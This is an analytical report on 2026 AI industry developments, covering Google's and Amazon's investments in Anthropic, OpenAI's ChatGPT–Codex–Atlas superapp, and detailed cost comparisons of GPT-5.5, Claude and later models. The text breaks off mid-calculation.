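On 24 April, Anthropic said that Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion. Google would invest another $30 billion only if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Earlier that week, Amazon had announced a similar deal to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

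The computing power that came with the money was probably more useful to Anthropic than the cash. Quartz (2026) reports that Google agreed to supply five gigawatts over five years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic also agreed to spend $100 billion to secure up to five gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). That is four times Amazon's maximum possible investment, so Amazon stood to get its money back as a supplier.

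OpenAI had been telling investors that its computing capacity, which it expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, gave it an advantage. Anthropic's new deals weakened that argument for later years, but they could do little for customers who were running into Claude's limits in April, because Anthropic expected significant new capacity only "in the coming months".

### Coincidence, reaction or plan?

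Some of the dates clearly followed earlier plans. Google made its announcements at an annual conference, which it must have scheduled well in advance. Anthropic began preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the release. Outside testers were also using GPT-5.5 before Opus 4.7 appeared, and Axios reports that some Nvidia employees had used it for several weeks.

The documented reactions are small additions to score comparisons, which companies can make in a few days, whereas training a model takes longer. OpenAI included Opus 4.7's scores in its GPT-5.5 announcement a week after Anthropic published them. Xiaomi compared its model with Kimi K2.6 within about three days. Moonshot's page takes some scores from the safety report on Opus 4.7, although its main table compares Kimi only with the older Opus 4.6.

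SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) describes the Codex update as OpenAI "hitting back". That is reasonable if it refers to Claude Code's success over the winter, but the update cannot have been a response to Opus 4.7, which came out the same day. One user on X, quoted by Nolan, found it suspicious that Anthropic admitted the faults in Claude Code on the day GPT-5.5 launched. But Anthropic had finished its repairs only three days earlier, which explains the date at least as well.

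OpenAI and Anthropic released models so often that some releases had to fall close together, and chance alone could easily have put Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a week apart. OpenAI's main models came out an average of 52 days apart, so the 15 days from a week before each release to a week after it make up 29% of the time (15 ÷ 52). If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, about three of its 11 releases in the previous section's table would have fallen within a week of one of OpenAI's (11 × 0.29 = 3.2). Three did: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1. The table leaves out several models, and 11 releases are too few to detect an occasional change of date. A company may still have moved a finished product forward or back by a few days, and nothing public rules that out.

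## What was the planned superapp, and what became of it?

OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, in a single desktop application, the superapp. It did not yet exist when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although at least one website had announced in early April that it was finished. OpenAI released it on 9 July, the same day as GPT-5.6. It included most of what OpenAI had described, but by then GPT-5.5 was no longer the company's best model.

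### The plan

"Superapp" usually means an app such as China's WeChat, where people can send messages, pay bills and shop in one place. OpenAI's version was mainly for work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the plan in March, and Simo confirmed it on X on 19 March. According to TechSpot, she wrote that when new bets start to work, as Codex had, it was "very important to double down on them".

OpenAI's three products did overlapping jobs, and no desktop application connected them. "That fragmentation has been slowing us down," Simo told staff, according to *OpenAI’s Superapp is Coming* (Law, 2026). OpenAI had launched the newest of the three, Atlas, in October 2025 as a browser that could carry out tasks on websites for its user.

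Summaries of the *Journal*'s story disagree about who ran the project. The Decoder (2026) reports that Brockman temporarily led the overhaul while Simo handled distribution, but TechSpot reports that Simo was in charge and Brockman helped. OpenAI built the new application more around its coding agent than its chatbot. Heath (2026), who interviewed Codex's leaders in late March, explains that OpenAI had come to see coding agents as useful for much more than coding.

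The superapp had a commercial purpose from the start. In its funding announcement of 31 March, OpenAI (2026) called it "a distribution and deployment strategy". OpenAI expected that people who used ChatGPT at home would find it familiar at work, and that the company would "capture more of the value created by agentic workflows". A week later, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described the plan for large customers. A platform called Frontier would manage all of a company's agents, and employees would work with them in the superapp.

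### The false report of 6 April

As of 16 April 2026, OpenAI had not released its planned superapp, a desktop application combining ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, wrote on 8 April that OpenAI was still "building towards" it. When OpenAI updated Codex on 16 April, Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* said the company was not releasing the combined application that day. S5 Labs' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT 5.5 and Merges Everything* (2026), dated 6 April, wrongly reports that OpenAI launched both the application and "ChatGPT 5.5" that day. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

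### One office task, with separate tools and with one

Suppose a sales manager has a folder of twelve monthly spreadsheets. She wants to email her team a monthly report that combines the spreadsheets with figures from the company's online customer database.

With separate tools, she might upload the spreadsheets to ChatGPT for analysis and use Atlas to collect the figures from the database. If the spreadsheets had different columns, she might ask Codex to write a program to combine them. She would then paste the results into a document and attach it to an email. Each product could do its part, but she would have to move the files between them and explain the job again each time.

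In a combined application, she describes the job once. The agent reads the folder, opens the database, writes the report and drafts the email, all in one conversation. The manager checks the report and approves the email before it goes out.

The table shows that much of this was already possible in April. It is based on OpenAI's announcement of the Codex update and on OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), which introduced the combined application.

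| Step | Codex after 16 April | ChatGPT desktop app from 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the spreadsheets | Yes | Yes |
| Get figures from the online database | Through a plugin, or by operating the user's ordinary browser on a Mac | Through a plugin or in the built-in browser |
| Write the report | Yes, with a preview beside the conversation | Yes, following the company's template |
| Email it | Through a plugin, or by operating the mail program on a Mac | Through a Gmail or Outlook plugin, or by operating the mail program |
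| Repeat it next month | Yes, on a schedule | Yes, on a schedule or when something happens, such as a new message |

Codex operated other programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It had its own cursor, so several agents could work in the background while the user did something else on the same Mac. This feature was not yet available on Windows or to users in the EU and the UK. OpenAI also added more than 90 plugins that connected the agent directly to other companies' software, including Microsoft's office programs.

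The built-in browser was the least finished part. A user could open a web page in it and attach comments to tell the agent what to change. But the agent could fully control only pages running on the user's own computer, such as a website under development, so it could not use the manager's customer database.

A feature that exists can still fail. GPT-5.5 completed 78.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the test of operating a computer through the screen. If the manager's job included two stages of similar difficulty, one in the database and one in the mail program, the agent would complete both

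0.787 × 0.787 = 62%

of the time. The plugins should do better, because they exchange data with the other program directly and don't depend on the agent clicking the right button. Either way, the manager would want to read the report before her team did.

### What Brockman said at the launch

At the press briefing on 23 April, Jason Hiner of the newsletter *The Deep View* asked Brockman whether GPT-5.5 would power the superapp. Brockman confirmed that it would, and that OpenAI would keep releasing the superapp in pieces. He said new features arriving that day were turning Codex from a coding app into "an app that is for anyone doing work with the computer". The headline of Hiner's article, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sets up agentic superapp*, is accurate, since OpenAI had released the model but not the full superapp.

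OpenAI had planned to release the superapp in pieces for at least a week. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told reporters on 16 April that the company was "building the super app out in the open", starting with developers. The piecemeal release makes it hard to name a single launch date and may have helped make the false report believable. But in April, customers could not get ChatGPT, Codex and a capable browser in one window.

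### What OpenAI delivered

In early June, OpenAI said it would merge Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into a desktop superapp within weeks (Chang, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the redesigned ChatGPT was also meant to handle personal tasks such as booking travel. OpenAI released the new desktop application on 9 July.

| Part of the plan | What customers got | Date |
|---|---|---|
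| ChatGPT and Codex in one application | The Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, with Codex as a separate view | 9 July |
| An agent for employees who don't program | ChatGPT Work, on the desktop, the web and phones | From 9 July |
| Atlas's ability to act on websites | A built-in browser, a second browser on OpenAI's servers and an extension for Google's Chrome | 9 July |
| One browser product instead of two | Closure of Atlas | Planned for 9 August |
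| Work that follows the user between devices | Synchronised conversations, for work done on OpenAI's servers | In an update after 9 July |

ChatGPT Work is the part that would do the sales manager's job. It can work on a project for hours, dividing it into steps, and produce documents, spreadsheets, slides and small websites. Administrators can decide which tools it may use, and OpenAI's models also review important actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI made the desktop version available on every plan, including the free one. Enterprise customers got the web and phone versions at once, and Business customers got them over the following days.

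*OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) called this the long-awaited super app, which is fair as far as the plan's three parts go. Atlas ended as a separate product nine months after its launch, but *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes the closure as a reshuffle, because the new built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files. It could therefore now access the manager's database.

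OpenAI only partly kept its promise of a "single system". According to release notes from OpenAI (2026), users switch between ChatGPT and Codex, and within ChatGPT they choose Chat for quick questions or Work for longer tasks. In the autumn, OpenAI (2026) was still releasing a model, Terra, for Work and Codex but not for Chat. Users therefore have to decide which part of the application to use for each job. This is easier than choosing between three applications, but it isn't the "one agent-first experience" that OpenAI described in March.

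In the first version, Work conversations started on the web or a phone did not appear in the desktop application, according to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026). A manager who started her report on the train had to open the website to continue it at her desk. OpenAI fixed this in the later update, though conversations that use files on a particular computer still stay on that computer. Chris (2026), in *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App*, found the application sluggish and warned that people who had never used Codex would have a lot to get used to.

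OpenAI's evidence that the application helped businesses comes from its own staff and selected customers. Angela Ferrante, a marketing executive at the software company Zapier, said ChatGPT Work had traced thousands of sales leads through the company's systems and found potential sales worth at least a million dollars. She did not say how many of these became actual sales. OpenAI also said its finance team had cut the time needed for forecasting and closing the monthly accounts from days to hours.

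Brockman had said GPT-5.5 would power the superapp, but ChatGPT Work ran on GPT-5.6 from its first day. GPT-5.5 contributed by running Codex during the eleven weeks before the launch. By 9 July, more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for work other than software development, which supports Brockman's claim that Codex was becoming a general office tool. However, growth had apparently slowed since April, when Codex gained a million weekly users in two weeks.

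Two of the plan's main advocates left their roles, and Brockman's role grew. Simo left OpenAI in July, and OpenAI replaced Dresser as head of revenue in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

### Claude Cowork and Anthropic's office tools

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its main rival to the superapp, two months before the *Journal* reported OpenAI's plan. ChatGPT Work therefore looks more like a response to Cowork than the reverse.

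Anthropic first concentrated on making Claude work inside programs that businesses already had. The Decoder's *Claude can now jump between Excel and PowerPoint on its own* describes a February update that let Claude run an analysis in Excel and then build a PowerPoint presentation from the results, without the user moving anything across. Claude could therefore do the middle part of the sales manager's job five months before ChatGPT Work. Anthropic also added connections to Google Workspace, Salesforce and Slack, and let administrators choose collections of plugins for particular teams. A finance department could, for example, give market data from FactSet only to its analysts.

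Anthropic released the first three office programs of its own on 10 November (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet with Claude built in, and Claude Data lets users build and share dashboards. In Claude Whiteboards, a user talks through a plan and Claude sets it out on a board that colleagues can edit (Simons, 2026, *Claude now has its own workplace tools*). Claude Meetings followed on 12 November as a test version for Team and Enterprise customers. It joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant, takes notes and can prepare documents or slides during the call.

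These tools compete more directly with Microsoft and Google, both of which have invested in Anthropic, than with OpenAI. They were also limited at first. Nicholas Lin, a product lead at Anthropic, described Sheets as fairly basic. For work such as financial modelling, he recommended Claude's add-ons for existing spreadsheets. He expected people to keep using Microsoft's and Google's products, especially for more advanced business work. His remarks appear in a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *Anthropic将发布办公套件整合AI功能 对抗微软、谷歌* (2026).

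The more ambitious step may have been Anthropic's attempt to bring other companies' applications into Claude, whereas OpenAI had combined its own products in one window. Customers of Adobe, Atlassian and HubSpot can open a version of those companies' software in Claude and work in it alongside the agent.

### Does a joined application tie customers in?

In a leaked April memo to staff, Dresser set out OpenAI's hope that better models would lead to more use, more use to deeper integration, and deeper integration to customers adopting several products. That, she wrote, "makes us harder to replace", as The Decoder reports. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI Is Unifying Its Tools Into a Superapp* describes the trade-off for businesses, which find the tools easier to adopt but come to depend on fewer suppliers.

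The dependence comes from what customers build up inside the application. A chat leaves little behind, so moving to another chatbot costs almost nothing. An agent accumulates scheduled tasks, permissions, connections and remembered preferences. Take an invented firm with 40 ChatGPT Business seats, where each employee has set up five scheduled tasks. If rebuilding and checking each task with another supplier takes half an hour, switching takes

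40 × 5 × 0.5 = 100 hours.

At $60 an hour, that is $6,000, compared with $9,600 for a year's subscriptions. A rival with a slightly better model would struggle to persuade this firm to switch.

Customers who depend on a supplier's formats also have to adapt to its changes. On 26 October, OpenAI stopped some Enterprise customers from creating new custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and files. Their existing ones still worked.

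However, businesses may never choose a single supplier. Microsoft, a long-standing investor in OpenAI, built its own office agent, Copilot Cowork, on Anthropic's technology, as Law reports. Ramp found that the heaviest spenders on AI buy from several suppliers. The firm with 40 seats can try Claude by buying ten seats for the people who would benefit most and leaving everything else, including its 200 scheduled tasks, where it is.

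Some of the connections are also portable. Both companies support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking models to outside tools. A business that builds such a link to its customer database can use it with either company's agent. Ordinary documents and spreadsheets also move easily. Schedules, permissions and an agent's memory of past work are harder to transfer.

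The tie is therefore likely to be strongest for small firms, which have less reason to pay for two suppliers and no one whose job is to compare them. Large customers, which provide most of the revenue, can afford to keep a second supplier. A combined application is more likely to affect which supplier gets their next task than to shut the other one out. Dresser allowed for this when she promised large companies that OpenAI's agents would work across the systems and tools they already used.

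## What did GPT-5.5 cost a business to use?

OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, but the new model often needed fewer tokens for the same job, so bills usually didn't double. In one independent set of tests, the cost rose about 20%, and GPT-5.5 was cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.7. Among customers who switched, costs rose between 49% and 92%. By November, GPT-5.5 was expensive compared with newer models.

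### List prices in April 2026

The last column of the table gives the cost of a large task in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000, including its intermediate reasoning.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $5.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $11.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 | $180 | $66.00 |
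| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | $10.00 |

The $1 difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 does not reliably show which would cost less in practice, because the two companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's new method could produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than its old one.

The price also depended on how quickly a customer needed the work done. OpenAI charged half the standard price for work sent through its Batch and Flex services, which suit jobs that can wait, and 2.5 times the standard price for priority processing. The insurer in the first section, which paid $250 a month to summarise 10,000 letters, would have paid $125 through Batch or Flex, or $625 for priority. In Codex, a fast mode produced text 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the cost.

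OpenAI also charges 10% more when a customer wants its data processed in a particular region, according to the company's price list. The surcharge applies to eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

None of this changed the price of a seat. The new model's cost affected heavy users on a subscription only through their usage limits or any extra credits they bought.

### How many fewer tokens would offset the higher price?

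OpenAI defended the increase by pointing out that GPT-5.5 was more intelligent and "much more token efficient", meaning that it used fewer tokens to do the same work. If it needed 40% fewer tokens of both kinds, the task in the table would cost

$11 × 0.6 = $6.60,

which is still 20% more than on GPT-5.4. Since the price per token had doubled, the two models would cost the same only if GPT-5.5 used 50% fewer.

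This calculation is generous to GPT-5.5, because a model has less control over its input than over its output. If a lawyer asks one question about a set of contracts, the contracts are the same length whichever model reads them. With 40% less output but the same input, the task would cost

$5 + ($6 × 0.6) = $8.60,

or 56% more than before. The output would have to shrink by 92% to bring the cost back to $5.50.

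Agents have more scope to save, because one that finishes in 30 steps instead of 50 also avoids 20 rereadings of the conversation.

### What the switch cost in practice

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning level used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index. But running the Index cost about 20% more, as in the first calculation above. That makes sense if most of the cost came from output tokens, which models use heavily when they reason at length about hard questions.

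OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many companies' models, studied ordinary use in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026). It compared requests from 21–23 April with requests from 25–28 April for customers who had mostly used GPT-5.4 and then moved to GPT-5.5.

| Length of the prompt, in tokens | Change in the median length of the answer | Change in cost per million tokens |
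|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

Summerville says shorter answers limited the cost increase for long prompts, but they can't be the whole explanation. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, answers became much longer, yet the cost rose less than it did for the shortest prompts.

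Caching probably also had an effect. Customers with prompts above 10,000 tokens had paid an average of $0.71 to $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.4, far below the $2.50 list price for input, so much of their input must have been cached text billed at a lower price. A small change in the share of text that was cached could change these averages considerably. The second period also included a weekend and the first did not, so customers may have been doing different work.

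OpenRouter's measure also leaves out any savings from finishing a job in fewer requests, because it divides the bill by the number of tokens. The cost per finished job may therefore have risen by less than 49% to 92%, at least for agents. For a business that mainly asked short questions, or wanted brief answers about very long documents, the cost could plausibly have nearly doubled.

### Did GPT-5.5 cost half as much as its competitors?

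In its launch announcement, OpenAI said GPT-5.5 delivered leading results on Artificial Analysis' Coding Index "at half the cost of competitive frontier coding models". It did not name those models in that sentence. The costs that Artificial Analysis published at launch are for its broader Intelligence Index, so they are only an indirect check on the claim.

At its medium reasoning level, GPT-5.5 matched the score of Opus 4.7 at its highest setting and cost about $1,200, while Opus cost $4,800. At its low level, GPT-5.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning and cost half as much, $500 instead of $1,000. With both models at their highest settings, GPT-5.5 was only 30% cheaper, which works out to about $3,400 in total, but it scored three points higher.

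"Half the cost" is therefore a fair summary of the comparison with Claude, and at the medium level GPT-5.5 cost less than half as much. The claim doesn't hold against Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched GPT-5.5's medium-level score for about $900, a quarter less. Gemini did score lower than GPT-5.5 on the coding tests in OpenAI's own announcement, but as the comparison with Claude showed, whether GPT-5.5 led in coding depended on the test.

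GPT-5.5 had a higher output price than Opus 4.7, so its lower bill must have come from using fewer tokens. If output made up nearly all the cost, a bill 30% lower implies about 42% fewer tokens:

0.7 × ($25 ÷ $30) = 0.58.

SemiAnalysis argued in its review of GPT-5.5 that a model's real price depends on its cost per task, not per token. Its example was Claude Mythos Preview, which cost five times as much per token as Opus but made up much of the difference by solving the same problem in fewer tokens.

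Even the cost per task doesn't show how much a company spends for each success. Suppose a company pays $10 for each attempt at a programming job, whichever model it uses, and the models succeed as often as they did on Datacurve's DeepSWE test. GPT-5.5, with a 70% success rate, would cost $14.29 per solved job ($10 ÷ 0.7), and Opus 4.7, with 54%, would cost $18.52. Somebody also has to check which attempts failed, and an engineer's time can easily cost more than the tokens.

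For many jobs, the choice of reasoning level mattered more than the choice of supplier. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to its highest level increased its score from 57 to 60 but made it cost about 2.8 times as much.

### How OpenAI kept the old speed

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 took no longer per token than GPT-5.4 in real use, although more capable models are often larger and larger models usually produce text more slowly. If GPT-5.5 also used 40% fewer tokens for a job, it would spend 40% less time generating text.

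OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with the machines that would run it, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, which each connect 72 graphics chips in one rack. A model too big for one chip has to be spread over several, and fast connections reduce the time the chips spend waiting for each other's results. Nvidia claimed that its new chips cut the cost per token of running advanced models by up to 35 times, according to Axios, but OpenAI's customers saw no such reduction in April.

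The other improvement OpenAI described concerns how the many computing cores in each chip share work. OpenAI had been dividing the requests on a chip into a fixed number of pieces, which works badly when some requests are much larger than others.

A chip with four cores might receive one request needing 80 units of work and two needing 10 each. If it cuts every request in two, two cores get 40 units each, while the other two get 10 each and then sit idle. The batch takes as long as 40 units of work. If the chip instead cuts the large request into sixteen pieces, it can give every core 25 units, and the batch finishes in 25.

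Codex used customer traffic to write rules that divide the work differently depending on the requests. This increased speed by over 20%. If the same chips therefore produce 20% more tokens in an hour, each token needs about 17% less chip time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2).

OpenAI did not pass that saving on to customers when it launched GPT-5.5, and instead doubled the price. It may have needed the saving to offset the cost of running a larger model, or it may have charged more because customers would pay more for a better one. OpenAI has not disclosed what the model costs to run, so we can't tell which.

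### The price cuts from July to November

GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, started at the same $5 and $30. OpenAI first cut the prices of the smaller models in that family, reducing GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on 30 July. On 21 August it lowered Sol's price to $4 and $20 in a promotion lasting at least three months, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

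The next generation brought a bigger price cut. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did even after the promotion, and that OpenAI described the new price as permanent. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens.

Anthropic cut its prices in September with Claude Opus 5.5. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which matched the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

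The table applies these prices to the task above and to the hour of agent work from the first section, in which the model mostly rereads its own conversation. It leaves out any charge for storing text in the cache and assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model and date of the price | Input | Reread input | Output | Large task | Hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
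| GPT-5.5, April | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $11.00 | $3.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $8.00 | $2.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $20.00 | $7.48 |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $16.00 | $4.14 |
| Claude Opus 5, before September | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $10.00 | $3.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8.00 | $2.07 |

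The price of a model at least as good as GPT-5.5 fell over the year. A customer still using GPT-5.5 in the autumn was paying nearly three times what the same tokens would have cost with GPT-6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* still lists the model at $5 and $30, compared with medians of $2 and $10 for similar models, and recommends its successor. The most powerful models did not become cheaper per token. GPT-6 Astra's input cost twice as much as GPT-5.5's, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still well above the April price.

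Astra's high list price is also misleading. On Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, Astra cost about the same to run as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored slightly better, according to a passage Willison quotes. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times as high, so it must have used far fewer tokens. GPT-5.5 had shown the same pattern to a lesser degree.

The cost of running agents also fell by more than the headline prices did. Opus 5.5's input and output prices were 20% below those of Opus 5, but rereading cost 60% less. Together, these cuts lower the cost of the table's hour of agent work by 45%. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates a saving of about 40% for typical work billed by the token, partly because the model also uses fewer tokens.

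Anthropic had made a similar change to its top model in early September. Forkast reports that Anthropic cut the price of rereading by 75%, to 25 cents per million tokens, and left input at $10 and output at $50. Anthropic estimated that this saved about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on agents. The change would reduce the cost of the hour in the table from $7.48 to $4.03, or 46%.

### Why prices fell

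In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI (2026) attributed the July cuts to years of efficiency improvements. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs it, which lowered the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that the model's experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would reduce its cost by only about 30%:

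0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70.

Other technical improvements must account for some of the remaining difference, but an 80% cut also looks like a response to competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers had come to care much more about price and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure. 许 notes in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that OpenAI announced the cut within three days of Moonshot releasing the weights for its new model, Kimi K3.

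The average price businesses paid fell along with list prices. In Ramp's data, reported by Fortune (2026), it dropped from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by early September. These averages are far below GPT-5.5's list prices because they include cached text. With cached text included, the hour of agent work on GPT-5.5 comes to 82 cents per million tokens. The peak came a month before GPT-5.5's launch, so the model's doubled price did not push the market average to a new high.

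In November, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that the average had fallen a further 21% in a single month. Such an average can fall even if no supplier cuts its prices, because customers can move routine work to cheaper models or cache more of it. Customers were at least moving work to cheaper models. Fortune reports that the most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

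Claude remained the more expensive of the two on average. An index from Ornn, which tracks what customers actually pay for tokens, showed Anthropic's average falling from more than $1.70 in mid-September to 83 cents in October, according to 许. OpenAI's was 45 cents. Very cheap models such as Luna pull OpenAI's average down, so the gap does not mean that Claude costs nearly twice as much for the same job.

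Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives the same 40% saving per task for Opus 5.5. Price cuts cost Anthropic some revenue. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites a second-hand estimate, made by the financial site ZeroHedge from the amended prospectus, that the cuts amounted to about $600 million in the third quarter, or between 3% and 4% of the quarter's revenue of almost $17 billion. The effect on the fourth quarter is likely to be larger, because Opus 5.5 and the cheaper rereading arrived only in the last month of the third.

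### Discounts for large customers

Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so list prices can overstate what they pay. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both companies gave discounts, but Anthropic took a hard line on discounting further use once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, while OpenAI saw an opportunity and was more flexible.

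In a hypothetical contract, a company expects to use $1 million of tokens in a year and buys them in advance at 15% off, for $850,000. Its programmers adopt the agent faster than expected and use all the tokens in eight months. At the same rate, the company needs another $500,000 of tokens, at list prices, for the remaining four months. The supplier would charge $425,000 for these if it extended the discount, but the full $500,000 if it refused, which would reduce the company's discount over the whole year from 15% to 10%.

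The customers whose use was growing fastest were the most exposed to Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI wanted them most. Anthropic presumably believed they would stay anyway. It had little reason to offer bargains in the spring, when it was short of computing capacity.

Falling prices made the policy less painful for customers who had committed to spend a set amount of money rather than buy a fixed number of tokens. If the company above switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 halfway through its contract and saved 40% on each task, its remaining money would pay for about two thirds more work than it would have on Opus 5.

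## What besides the model and its price decided a purchase?

How a business could buy a model sometimes mattered as much as the model's scores. Anthropic had the advantage in cloud sales until late April 2026, when OpenAI won the right to sell through Microsoft's rivals. OpenAI had more computing capacity than Anthropic in the spring and more acceptable data terms in the summer. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic did not visibly affect the company's commercial sales. There is better evidence of how most of these factors worked than of how many customers they influenced.

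### Buying through a cloud provider

A large company's contract with its cloud provider can be worth more than any discount from OpenAI or Anthropic. Such companies often promise to spend at least a set amount with Amazon, Google or Microsoft in return for lower prices, and must pay the difference if they fall short. AI models bought through the provider can count towards that minimum.

Suppose a retailer has committed to spend $10 million with Amazon this year but is on course to spend only $9.4 million. If it buys $600,000 of tokens directly from an AI company, it pays $10.6 million, because it still owes Amazon the full $10 million. Buying the same tokens through Amazon adds nothing to its bill, because they count toward the $10 million it already owes.

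Buying a model through a cloud provider also saves paperwork, since the customer's security team has already approved the provider and its finance department already pays the provider's bills. InfoQ (2026) reports that more than 100,000 organisations use Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many companies.

Anthropic benefited from this first. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half the company's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the share was the same in the first half of 2026, that was about $8 billion in six months, including the cloud providers' cut, which Anthropic counts as its own revenue. Some of these customers would have bought Claude directly if they had needed to, so the marketplaces did not create all of those sales.

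Microsoft's exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models weakened OpenAI's position. In an April memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser wrote that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many meant Amazon's Bedrock. Amazon had recently announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and Dresser called demand through the new partnership "frankly staggering".

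The memo was meant to encourage a sales team and gave no figures. OpenAI gave up income to change the arrangement, which is better evidence that it was losing sales. On 27 April, four days after GPT-5.5's launch, Microsoft (2026) published the new terms. The table combines them with details from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

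| | Before | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds that could resell OpenAI's models | Microsoft's only | Any |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% until 2030, up to a fixed total |

Microsoft also kept the right to receive OpenAI's products first, unless it cannot support them and chooses not to.

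OpenAI put GPT-5.5 and Codex on Bedrock the next day, but only as a limited preview (OpenAI, 2026). They became generally available in June at OpenAI's own prices, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). Even then, GPT-5.5 ran in only one of Amazon's American regions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*, so a company that had to process its data in Europe could not use it through Bedrock.

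GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's best model on 9 July. By then GPT-5.5 had been generally available on Amazon for less than six weeks, so selling through Amazon probably helped its successors more. The Amazon release also makes OpenAI's summer sales harder to interpret, because a customer who started paying OpenAI in July may have been waiting for Amazon to offer its models rather than for a better model.

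Cloud resale may eventually weaken both companies' hold on their customers. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects most customers to use several models. Jassy has an obvious interest in this, since Amazon earns money whichever model they choose, but he is probably right that switching is easier when the bill, security controls and contract stay the same.

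### Help with installation

The insurer that used GPT-5.5 to summarise 10,000 letters a month paid $250 for the tokens. Before it could do so, somebody had to connect the model to the claims system, test the summaries and decide which ones a person should check. If that took two engineers six weeks at $100 an hour, it cost

2 × 6 × 40 × $100 = $48,000,

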